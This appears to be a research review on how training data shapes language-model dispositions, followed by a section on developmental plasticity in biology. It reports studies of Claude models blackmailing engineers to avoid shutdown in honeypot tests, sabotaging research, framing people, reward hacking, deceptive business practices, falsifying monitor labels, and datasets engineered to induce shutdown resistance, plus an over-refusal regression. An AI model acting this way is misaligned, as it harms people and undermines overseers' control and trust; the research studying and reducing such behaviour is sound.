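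Conmy's experiment on political censorship is even clearer, because the training data contained almost nothing relevant to delete. A Llama model trained on a Qwen model's responses denied about 35% of documented facts that are unwelcome to the Chinese government, compared with about 1% before training. A classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 training examples as being about sensitive Chinese subjects, and removing them did not lower the rate. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers reduced it to about 5%. Adding the same prompts with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%, close to Qwen's own rate.

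Conmy's results on negative emotion differ from Google DeepMind's. A Qwen student of a notably gloomy Gemma model expressed more distress than a student of a Llama model trained on the same kind of prompts, so the teacher mattered here. Removing every response that a judge scored as even slightly negative did not eliminate the difference. A stricter filter dropped nearly twice as many examples but lowered the average score only from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10. The two studies used different models, and together they suggest that the same trait can depend on the prompts in one pipeline and on the teacher in another.

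### Habits from one part of the data

Developers can find the cause of some habits. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one thing. A chunk also has accidental features, such as a typical phrasing or layout, and a model can learn to use these as cues. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The cue could be as narrow as a single word, since Haiku said no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" but never to "2+5=7?".

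The researchers built one tool to find such failures and another to trace them. SURF, the search tool, needs only access to a model's responses:

1. The user writes a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right.
2. The tool combines up to five features of prompts at random, drawn from a list extracted from real training data, and a language model writes prompts that have them.
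3. The target model answers, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
4. Features that appear in the worst cases become more likely in the next round, and the cycle repeats for up to about 20 rounds.

Searches found prompts that caused wrongful contradiction in every model tested. These made up 52% of the final prompts for Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The percentages measure how easily a search finds failures, not how often users encounter them. In most experiments, rephrased versions of the prompts still caused failures in tens of percent of samples, so the failures did not depend only on exact wording.

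TURF, the tracing tool, needs the training data, so Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1. A language model first lists ten features of every training prompt and ten of every response. Given a bad answer, the tool identifies the feature most responsible for the failure and finds the 1,000 most similar features among the training responses. It then counts how often each feature of the failing prompt occurs alongside them, and the one with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

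Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in reply to formally worded questions that had nothing to do with programming. The tool linked this to elaborate vocabulary, which matched 831 of the 1,000 responses. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 also claimed that its developer had made other companies' models. The source was 220 prompts, out of about 940,000 examples, that taught it who had made it.

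Such a match is only a correlation, so the researchers also retrained models with altered data. About 250 examples had taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane, but it had also learned to reject true claims in the same format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Including fewer of these examples reduced the error, as did adding examples that accepted true claims, and the retrained models still rejected false claims over 90% of the time. The 250 examples belonged to a larger dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back. Removing that whole dataset lowered the error further, so the 250 examples and the rest of the dataset had reinforced each other.

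Deletion worked here, although it failed for most of the habits that Rosser and Lee studied. This is plausibly because nothing else in the data taught the model to reject true inventions, whereas thousands of examples of many kinds can bring out a general assistant manner. Later preference training and RL strengthened some of the accidental habits and weakened others, and Murray and colleagues found no way to predict which.

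### Foreseeing side effects

Tracing a fault in a finished model back to its training data is slow and sometimes impossible, so it would be useful to predict faults from the data instead. Mukherjee and colleagues could use a known behaviour's rate on the training subject to predict how far it would spread. Reading a dataset and naming the behaviour it will cause is harder, and only a few dozen surprising behaviours were known, too few to test how well anyone could do it. Ye and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, therefore set out to produce many more.

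They chose eight target behaviours, among them resisting shutdown, threatening the user, encouraging drunk driving and acting distressed. A dataset had to increase the target behaviour, read like ordinary post-training data, and give a reader no reason to expect the effect. Candidates came from four methods:

- An evolutionary search kept a population of short dataset descriptions. A language model wrote datasets from them, a small model trained on each, and the best descriptions survived with small changes.
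- A generator trained by RL rewrote real examples. Its reward for each one was an estimate of how much a training step on that example would raise the target behaviour, which is close to using influence functions in reverse.
- Two methods adapted from subliminal learning used a teacher with the target behaviour in its system prompt. One had the teacher write new responses and then removed any that hinted at the behaviour. The other kept existing responses that the system prompt made more likely.

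The search could have exploited errors made by the judges that guided it, so Ye and colleagues rescored all 9,119 candidates with stronger judges it had not used, and 6,575 still increased the target behaviour. One dataset contains everyday questions with ordinary answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Of all the datasets, 72% also had their effect on all five other models tested, but only 53% of the most surprising ones did.

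Machine-learning researchers then tried to predict the effects. Each read nine datasets, one of them an attention check, and picked from the list of eight the behaviour they thought each dataset would cause. Four people failed the check and were excluded, which left 21 participants and 168 scored predictions about 64 datasets. A prediction was correct if the dataset increased the chosen behaviour. The participants were correct 63% of the time, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was correct 86% of the time on the same datasets. Chance was 50%, because a typical dataset increased about half of the eight behaviours.

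The high baseline makes both scores look better than they are. Some 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so a participant who always gave that answer would have outscored the researchers. GPT-5.6 often gave the same answer when it missed the intended behaviour. Under a stricter count that accepts only the behaviour the search had aimed for, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 scored 57%, compared with 12.5% for chance. Larger models were not consistently better.

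These scores don't show how predictable ordinary training data is. Ye and colleagues built the datasets to be surprising, which should make them harder to predict than typical ones. But the test was also easier than a developer's real problem, because participants knew that every dataset had a side effect and that it was on a list of eight. Without a list, AI auditors with four guesses each did not come close to the intended side effect for 19% of the datasets.

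No one could always predict a side effect from the data alone, because the outcome can also depend on the training run. Some of the datasets did not reproduce their side effect when Ye and colleagues trained on them again.

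## Can developers curate data to produce the dispositions they want?

Developers can also write data meant to produce a disposition they want. The most detailed public account of such an attempt is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn, et al., 2026), which describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from blackmailing people in safety tests.

### Why Claude blackmailed engineers

In these tests, a model works as an agent that reads and sends a fictional organisation's emails. In the best-known scenario, the emails reveal that an engineer is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Other scenarios tempt the model to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the same account.

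Kutasov and colleagues considered three causes. Anthropic's harmlessness training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training on other tasks such as coding might have generalised badly, or a gap in the safety training might have left the model to fall back on its pretraining prior. They now think the gap is mostly responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness data consisted of chats without tools, while the honeypots require the model to act through tools such as email.

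On this account, the scenario reads like the opening of a thriller, and the model continues it as an AI in such a story would. Two experiments fit this account. In a honeypot about cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a random name than when it was named Claude. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs before giving it ordinary chat training. It misbehaved less in the honeypots than a model trained without the stories, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Tice and colleagues likewise found, in models pretrained from scratch, that text about AIs can change how a model behaves as an AI.

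The evidence against the other two causes is weaker. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its alignment training on a smaller model, misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, which suggests that this training didn't reward blackmail. But the run focused on alignment data, so it didn't test whether the much larger mixture of coding and other tasks in Claude 4's training had encouraged the behaviour.

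### Good behaviour and good reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training on near-copies of the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not use those means and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Then they generated new responses to the same kind of scenario with an extra system prompt that told the model to think carefully about its role, act openly and leave final decisions to people. They removed this prompt before training the model on the new responses.

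The table shows how often the model took the misaligned action afterwards, averaged over blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | about 85 million | about 1% |
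| Advice to users facing dilemmas | about 3 million | about 1% |

Every transcript in the second row shows an AI doing the right thing in nearly the same situation, yet the training removed only a third of the misbehaviour. One plausible reason is that these were the model's own responses. If it already resists 78% of the time, examples of resisting are close to what it would produce anyway, so training on them changes it little. The responses behind the third row were generated with the extra prompt and have different content. In a sample response without the prompt, an AI that assesses damaged ships weighs its goals and its rival's safety record, then declines sabotage in a sentence. With the prompt, an AI in another scenario calls the measure used to judge it unfair, explains why altering the data would still be deceptive, and decides to object through proper channels.

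Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour further by placing a system prompt that encourages ruthlessness before well-behaved responses during training. This is inoculation prompting in reverse. The prompt makes good behaviour less likely, so training has more to correct.

In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma. In one example, a security architect at a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to cut off more of the network without human approval. The response explains the trade-off and suggests faster approval procedures, but leaves the threshold to the people responsible for the grid. None of the examples involve tools or an AI under threat. Training on this dataset worked as well as training on a set of near-copies 28 times its size, and the resulting model did better than the others on a broader automated audit.

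To make the dataset, Claude wrote a scenario, reviewed the prompt, drafted a response, and then rewrote the response using the relevant part of its constitution. The constitution is Anthropic's written description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. When Claude skipped the prompt review, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error. When it skipped the rewriting, the rate was 19%, close to the original 22%. Data that differs from the test is therefore not enough to improve behaviour on it, and most of the gain came from the quality of the responses. Rewriting can change length, tone and content at once, so the experiment doesn't show that the explanations alone caused the improvement.

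Training on the test can also hide a problem. After training on near-copies of the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed at a rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. Haiku 4.5 also trained on near-copies, so its score is weak evidence of its general disposition. Later models' scores are better evidence, but the test is narrow. In a July 2026 follow-up, Anthropic describes frontier models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels used to monitor other AIs.

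### Documents compared with chat transcripts

If unwanted behaviour comes from the pretraining prior, training on text that resembles pretraining data might correct it. Kutasov and colleagues generated blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents consistent with a world in which Claude follows its constitution. They added stories about admirable AIs, trained a model on the mixture, and then gave it generic chat training. With a large dataset that emphasised the stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest dataset they tried.

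About 12,000 of the stories showed characters with good "mental health", who set boundaries and handled self-criticism calmly. The narration described their inner life as well as their actions. Adding these stories to the other documents cut blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content matters or any stories about kind AIs would work.

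To compare formats, they turned each document into a chat in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with the document's content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better, and made up less about it, than models trained on the chats. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. They attribute the documents' advantage to pretraining, which accustoms a model to learning facts from documents, and add that a chat may also teach the model that the assistant invents answers on the subject. Models that recalled the constitution well also tended to blackmail less, so they had learned more than how to recite the text. But the models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

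Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026) reports a similar gap between stating traits and showing them. The team wrote a list of traits for Gemini 3 Flash, then generated documents describing a Gemini that has them and chats in which the assistant shows them. The documents were much more effective than the chats at teaching the model to state the traits. Early versions of the model could state them but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

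The team then tested behaviour in settings unlike the training chats, which were single exchanges of advice. In one test, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to endorse delusions, and in another, an auditing model pressed it for five turns to violate a trait. Chat training improved results on all four alignment tests, mildly to significantly. Document training improved most of them, and the two often worked better together. The final models' general ability scores were mostly unchanged, but the team had spent weeks on failed attempts at document training, which often severely reduced ability. It suspects that starting from a pretrained model helped, because document training can erase chat skills a model has already learned.

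This work builds on *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026), in which Anthropic trained models to understand their model spec, the document describing how they should behave, before alignment training began. Google DeepMind summarises the study as showing that the documents used in this training shape how a model generalises from later chat examples, and that explaining the reasons for a behaviour can help.

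### Do the gains last through reinforcement learning?

Most of a developer's reinforcement learning (RL) has nothing to do with values, and it could undo what a model learned from the documents. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three were trained on the constitution documents and then received generic fine-tuning, high-quality harmlessness examples, or answers to questions about Claude's values. All four then went through RL on tasks that target harmlessness. Versions that were better aligned at the start stayed better aligned throughout, both in avoiding misbehaviour and in showing admirable behaviour. Because the RL rewarded harmlessness, this is an easier test than RL on tasks that reward only results.

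OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a harder test with a much less favourable result. The team trained two copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, each on 340 million tokens of documents written by Tice and colleagues. One copy got the documents with good AIs, the other got those with bad AIs, and a third copy got neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

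On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the three models ranked as expected, though with smaller differences. In chat tests, the model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents mostly scored alike, and both matched or outperformed the model trained on neither. When tested as agents, the three averaged about the same. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of document may make misalignment more prominent to a model, which then learns good behaviour more efficiently from RL.

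Anthropic's largest datasets were about the same size as OpenAI's, so the number of tokens doesn't explain the disagreement. The content might explain it, because OpenAI's documents portrayed fictional AIs in set situations, while many of Anthropic's described Claude itself and the principles behind its behaviour. Anthropic also trained on alignment data after the documents, while OpenAI deliberately left such data out. Neither team varied these factors one at a time.

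Training on documents also failed to protect a model from the emergent misalignment that follows reward hacking, where the reward favours misbehaviour. *Inoculation prompting* had provided this protection by presenting reward hacking as acceptable during training, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether documents could do the same. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents, some 200 million tokens, which explained that reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws in their training environments. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their own methods would reduce the risk of learning to reward hack.

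Curated rewards may produce more durable dispositions than documents do. Jagadeesh and colleagues used RL to train a model on beneficial traits. Hostile persona prompts were less effective at pushing this model into bad health advice than at pushing a baseline trained with the same amount of computation. Prompts that asked for more helpful health answers steered both models about equally, so the first model hadn't simply stopped following instructions.

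### What else the examples teach

A dataset can teach a bad habit even if each example in it is good. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague, so it wrote example chats in which Gemini did this. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?". When nearly every example has the form "in situation X, do Y", a model can lower its loss by always doing Y.

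The team built a tool to catch this before training. A language model reads batches of examples and lists recurring patterns, a second step merges the lists, and a judge counts each pattern across a larger sample. The counts showed that many responses opened by validating the user's feelings. The team suspected that these openings led the model to endorse delusions. Removing those examples and retraining cut such openings from 26% to 20% of responses, but the delusion score barely changed.

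Fiction can also teach a model traits that its writer did not intend. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on stories about human characters, in which one type of character had a distinctive and deliberately odd trait. The assistant took on traits from characters it resembled. In one case, it gave careful advice about a tripping circuit breaker, but after a rude message it recommended bypassing the breaker. Developers who write stories about admirable AIs therefore also have to consider how the human characters behave.

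The way a character talks about itself can also have wide effects. In October 2026, *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, by Wu, Li and colleagues, tested a prediction from Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. In this theory, one core belief about the self, such as being incapable, shapes a person's immediate thoughts, ways of coping, attention and explanations of events. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write immediate reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus, from each of six beliefs (being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and their opposites). They trained ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights on about 343 of these short replies per belief.

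To measure the result, they wrote a questionnaire with clinicians. Each item describes a situation and offers six replies, one per belief. The model's choice is the reply r with the highest average log-probability per token, given the question c:

$$s(r \mid c) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t} \log p(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$$

Dividing by the length |r| keeps short replies from being chosen merely because they have fewer tokens. On kinds of questions not covered in training, such as how the speaker copes or explains an event, models chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from 16.7% before training. Training on neutral replies to the same situations didn't reproduce the shift. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was 22 percentage points when the sentences were the model's own replies and 11 when they appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet.

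The training also changed how the models answered factual questions, although the training data contained none. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained on the "incapable" reactions said "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on the "capable" ones. When "I don't know" was not an option, both groups answered about the same number of questions correctly, so the training had changed a disposition and left the capability intact. A standard safety check would not have detected the change, because the models gave misaligned answers to at most 0.1% of questions and still refused harmful requests.

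Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean only a pattern of responses, and some results don't fit their theory. Training on "unlovable" reactions had no clear effect on behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, much of the questionnaire shift was a general preference for certain replies, whatever the situation. When the researchers subtracted that preference, the shift fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. The "I don't know" result is stronger evidence because Wu and colleagues had predicted it and it appeared in all five sets of models they tested.

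### Side effects of a trained character

Character training means fine-tuning a model to have a chosen personality. *Opening the black box of character training* (Lambert, 2025) describes an open recipe. A teacher model prompted with a written list of traits produces the preferred responses, the untrained student produces the rejected ones, and the student learns from the pairs by DPO. The student then trains on its own reflections about its character. Lambert's main lesson is that a character is easy to instil, but the data can easily express a different character from the one the developer intended.

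*Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) measured this on versions of Qwen-2.5-7B trained with the recipe on eleven characters, including loving, humorous, sarcastic, good and deliberately misaligned. The models answered moral dilemmas and judged one another's answers against each list of traits. The method gives each model j a share t_j of the total trust and converts it into a score, where N is the number of models:

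$$\text{Elo}_j = 1500 + 400\log_{10}(N t_j)$$

On average, a model gained 156 points on the trait it was trained for, which multiplies its share of trust by 10^{156/400}, or about 2.5. Training on any character except "good", even "loving", lowered the score for goodness. The sarcastic model gained 140 points on the misalignment list, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. Telling the original model to be sarcastic did not have this effect, because the judges took the sarcasm for a performance.

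The comparison between sarcasm and misalignment should be treated with caution because the scoring gives more weight to judges that rank high on the same list, so the misalignment ranking depends most on the judgments of the most misaligned models. The side effects also vary between models. *Context Awareness* fine-tuned eleven character-trained models on corrupted data that causes emergent misalignment. In Qwen 2.5 7B, every character reduced the misalignment, even the humorous and mathematical ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, most characters did too, but sarcasm made it much worse.

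Success at instilling the intended trait depends on the model as well. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trained four models to make cautious choices about money. The target followed a standard rule, which values an amount x by

$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

Under this rule, an agent is indifferent between a guaranteed $57 and a 50% chance of $200, although the gamble is worth $100 on average. All four models could play the cautious character when a prompt described it, but training instilled it much more easily in the two Gemma models than in the other two. In all four, a written character worked better when it described what kind of agent the model is than when it listed procedures, though the two versions differed in more than grammatical form.

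### Characters outside chat

Character training mostly uses chats, and the character weakens in other settings. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* tested ten characters, all trained with the same recipe, in three small models. A classifier tried to identify the character from a model's writing, first in chat replies and then in emails the model sent while working as an agent. Its macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the classifier misses a character's texts or mislabels others as that character's, was 0.86 to 0.94 on chat replies and 0.29 to 0.55 on emails. Guessing would give about 0.09.

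The classifier had learned from chat replies, so it may have missed characters that appeared differently in emails. A further experiment partly addressed this by having a model draft the email without the agent's instructions and tools. The character was then easier to recognise, which showed that most of the gap came from the agent setting and some from the email format.

The weakness resembles the gap that Kutasov and colleagues blame for blackmail, and their remedy was simple. They added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to RL tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in chat. The user's request stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. Claude's behaviour on the honeypots then improved slightly but significantly faster during training.

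### What Opus 4.8 gained and lost

Developers can also curate data by leaving some out. The business-skills training that had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest was part of a component that also covered resistance to adversarial agents. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* reports that Anthropic dropped this component from Opus 4.8, released in May 2026.

Honesty improved from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. In its announcement, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is about four times less likely to let flaws in its own code pass without comment, and that its rate of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, is substantially lower.

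Other things got worse. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a reading of Anthropic's system card for the model, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds some backsliding on computer use, adversarial situations and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Mowshowitz thinks the dropped training is the likely cause. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points to another regression. On a test of social bias, accuracy on questions with a definite answer fell from 88% to 81% to 72% over recent versions, mostly because the model answered "cannot be determined". Part of that decline came before Opus 4.8, so the dropped component can't explain all of it.

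Business performance fell too. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, by Andon Labs, reports how the model did at running a simulated vending business. Earlier Claude models, including Opus 4.7, had used deceptive and power-seeking business practices. Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned much less at its highest effort setting. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, so that it had to compress its notes and lost information. At a lower setting, where it reasoned about as much as Opus 4.7, it did better but still trailed the older model. That result is consistent with a loss of business skill.

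Removing this component wasn't the only change between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so these comparisons can't show how much of each gain or loss came from removing it. A controlled test would train the same model with and without the component. The experiments with swapped teachers suggest also training a third version that keeps the adversarial scenarios but replaces the responses with ones that stand firm without deceiving anyone.

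## What is developmental plasticity, and what resembles it in neural networks?

The experiments so far change a network's training data and measure how its behaviour changes. Biologists run similar experiments by raising animals with the same genes in different surroundings. Developmental plasticity is the ability of one set of genes (a genotype) to produce different bodies and behaviour (phenotypes) in different environments as the organism grows. *Plasticity as a developing trait* uses the term only for durable, sometimes irreversible changes, not for quick responses that easily reverse. Similarly, training makes lasting changes to a network's weights, while a prompt affects only the responses that follow it.

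### The water flea's helmet

Water fleas of the genus *Daphnia* are freshwater crustaceans, and some grow a larger helmet when they sense chemicals that predators release into the water. In *Modality matters for the expression of inducible defenses*, Herzog and Laforsch (2013) raised genetically identical animals without predator chemicals, with chemicals from tadpole shrimps, or with chemicals from backswimmers, which are predatory bugs. The helmet was 26%, 32% and 38% as long as the body, respectively. When backswimmers hunted the animals, those raised with backswimmer chemicals had an 80% higher survival rate than those raised without predator chemicals.

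The helmet is not quite permanent. *Daphnia as an Emerging Epigenetic Model Organism* describes an experiment on another species in which helmets shrank after the chemicals were gone. The young of exposed mothers also had helmets, even if they had never been exposed themselves.

Herzog and Laforsch list four conditions for such a defence to evolve. The defence has to work, it has to have some disadvantage when predators are rare, the animal needs a reliable cue, and the danger has to vary. If predators were always present, a helmet that grew regardless of any cue would do just as well.

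### A reaction norm in numbers

A reaction norm is a curve showing which trait a genotype produces at each value of an environmental factor. The idea comes from the German biologist Richard Woltereck, who in 1909 plotted the head height of several *Daphnia* strains against their food supply. *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock* reports that each strain had its own curve. *Hazards inherent in interdisciplinary behavioral research* (Crews, Weisberg and Sarkar, 2015) reports that the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky later argued that an organism inherits the norm rather than the trait.

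*A reaction norm perspective on reproducibility* defines the curve as an expected value, where Y is the trait and x the state of the environment:

$$h(x) = \mathbb{E}(Y \mid x)$$

The expectation averages over differences between individuals, much as the disposition score E_B averages over a model's random responses.

Carter, Lind and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of a predator-induced, nonlinear reaction norm*, measured the curve for another *Daphnia* defence, small spikes on the neck called neckteeth. They raised 12 clones from two English ponds in seven concentrations of a chemical from predatory midge larvae, and scored each animal's neckteeth from 0 to 100. An S-shaped curve fitted the scores:

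$$h(x) = \frac{A}{1 + e^{(x_0 - x)/s}}$$

A is the highest score, x₀ the concentration that produces half of it, and s the width of the transition. Clones from a pond with only midges averaged A = 74, x₀ = 0.13 and s = 0.05. Clones from a pond that also had fish averaged 55, 0.42 and 0.08. Fish prefer large prey, and neckteeth are no defence against them. Putting these averages into the formula gives two curves:

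| Chemical (microlitres per millilitre) | Midge pond | Fish and midge pond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 68 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 40 |
| 1 | 74 | 55 |

The gap between the ponds is 62 points at a concentration of 0.25 but 19 at 1, so comparing them at a single concentration would reveal little about how the genotypes differ. Clones also vary around these averages, especially in the fish pond, where the threshold was 0.42 ± 0.25.

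### Critical periods

An environment's effect on an organism can depend on when the organism encounters it. In *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure*, Hubel and Wiesel (1970) sewed one eye of kittens shut at different ages and recorded from cells in the visual cortex. Three months of closure from birth cut the share of cells that the eye could influence from 85% to about 7%. In the fourth and fifth weeks of life, three or four days of closure were enough to cause a sharp decline. Susceptibility disappeared around the end of the third month, and closing an adult cat's eye for over a year had no detectable effect. When Hubel and Wiesel reopened an eye after three months of closure, the cortex recovered very little, even over five years.

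They dated the start of this critical period to about the fourth week. *A Critical Look at Critical Periods* argues that the late start is an artifact of the measurement, which compares the cortex's responses to the two eyes. In the first week after a kitten or mouse opens its eyes, closing the eye opposite the recorded side of the brain leaves responses to that eye fairly normal but stunts responses to the open one, damage that the comparison misses. Achille and colleagues applied the idea of a critical period to image classifiers trained on blurred pictures.

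### Genetic assimilation

A trait that once needed an environmental trigger can evolve to appear without it. Waddington (1953), in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, heated fruit fly pupae to 40°C for four hours. About 34% of the flies that emerged had a gap in a small wing vein or lacked the vein, whereas unheated flies from the same stock never did. Waddington bred only from the affected flies, heated their offspring, and repeated this. By the 23rd generation, 97% of heated flies were affected.

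In each generation, Waddington also left some pupae unheated. Affected flies first appeared among these in generation 14. By breeding from such flies, he produced four lines in which 67% to 95% of flies had the defect without heat shock.

Suppose many genes each push a fly slightly towards the defect, which appears when the total push reaches 10. Heat adds 4. If the original flies range from 3 to 7 without heat, none show the defect until they are heated, and then only those at 6 or more do. Breeding from the affected flies raises the range in later generations. Once it reaches 8 to 12, every heated fly has the defect, and so do many unheated ones. Heat let Waddington see which flies had the relevant genes, and his selection made those genes common. He thought new mutations were an unlikely explanation because the lines differed in many genes and had had few generations to acquire them. Sabarís,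 Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion for a related trait, extra wing veins, using genomic analysis in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*.

The biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard built a general theory of evolution on such cases in a 2003 book, and restated the theory in *Developmental Plasticity and the Origin of Species Differences* (2005). A new trait can start when a mutation or a change in the environment reorganises development. If the trait affects survival or reproduction, and individuals differ genetically in how they develop it, selection then adjusts how often and in what form it appears. She calls this genetic accommodation, and concludes that in evolution, genetic change more often follows a new trait than initiates it. One of her examples is a goat that was born with defective front legs and learned to walk on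 its hind legs. Dissection after its death showed striking changes in its leg muscles, hind-leg bones and pelvis, which probably involved little or no genetic change.

### Three ways to map biology onto networks

Researchers who compare networks with organisms disagree about which part of a network corresponds to the genotype.

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, compare the weights to the genotype and the prompt to the environment. A trained model responds differently to different prompts without its weights changing, just as genetically identical *Daphnia* can grow different helmets. Training, which changes the weights slowly, corresponds to evolution. Biologists have made a similar comparison. *Computational Modelling of Plasticity-Led Evolution* (2022) notes that a standard model of gene regulation is mathematically equivalent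 to a recurrent neural network, which feeds its output back in as input. The network's output for an unfamiliar input corresponds to an organism's plastic response to a new environment, and retraining the network corresponds to genetic accommodation.

Wang (2020), in *The Curious Case of Developmental BERTology*, treats the architecture and, to a large degree, the starting weights as nature, and learning from data as nurture. The paper compares pretraining to a long larval stage and fine-tuning to a short maturation. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, start development earlier. In their analogy, each generation inherits the written description of an algorithm, development runs from coding the algorithm through training the model, and the weights are the growing body. Evolution happens across the research field, as new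 papers copy some features of earlier algorithms and drop others.

A different view is that training is analogous to both evolution and development. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) argues that training a network from random weights may be closer to simulating evolution than to an adult learning a new concept, because an adult starts with a brain that evolution and childhood have already shaped. *Towards a neural architecture of language* (2022) considers using this idea to justify training language models on more sentences than anyone hears in a lifetime, since pretraining could supply what evolution gave humans. It then objects that pretraining teaches particular languages, whereas the ability humans evolved is not specific to any language.

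Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, try to separate evolution from learning. An outer loop that stands for evolution produces a wiring pattern, and a model that inherits this pattern then learns from 100 million tokens, roughly a child's exposure to language. This model performed as well as or better than two closely matched control models on language tasks and at matching human behaviour and brain data. Kotar and Tuckute call the work preliminary.

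The choice of mapping changes how an experiment is interpreted. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, they changed the model's environment under Wang's mapping and its genes under Ku's. Wang's mapping is the natural choice for explaining how training data shapes dispositions, because it treats the data as the environment. Ku and colleagues' mapping has been tested experimentally in more detail.

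### When a network relies on its prompt

Evolutionary theory predicts that plasticity is advantageous when the environment changes often and the organism has reliable cues about the environment's current state. In a stable environment, a fixed trait is better because it avoids the disadvantages of plasticity. Ku and colleagues tested whether the same rule predicts when a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, relies on its prompt (in-context learning) and when it relies on its weights (in-weight learning). In the training tasks, they varied environmental stability, which is how little the correct answers change from one training step to the next, and cue reliability, which is how accurately the examples in the prompt indicate the current answers.

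In one task, the network had to predict points on a wave:

$$f_t(x) = A_t \sin(x + \phi_t)$$

The prompt gave ten example points, and the researchers made these cues less reliable by adding random noise. The wave's height A and shift φ drifted over training according to

$$\theta_t = \alpha\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde\theta_t$$

where θ stands for the pair (A, φ) and θ̃ for a fresh random pair. At α = 1 the wave never changed, and at α = 0 every step had a new one.

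The other task used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters, each assigned a hidden label of 0 or 1. The network had to classify an image after seeing a prompt with two labelled images, one of which showed the same character. It could copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights. A prompt label was correct with probability ρ, and a character's hidden label stayed the same from one step to the next with probability γ, so the stability α is 2γ − 1.

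To see which source a trained network preferred, Ku and colleagues gave it prompts that contradicted its training. They measured how far its answer lay from what the prompt implied (E_ICL) and from what its training implied (E_IWL), and combined the two errors:

$$S = \frac{E_{\text{IWL}}}{E_{\text{ICL}} + E_{\text{IWL}}}$$

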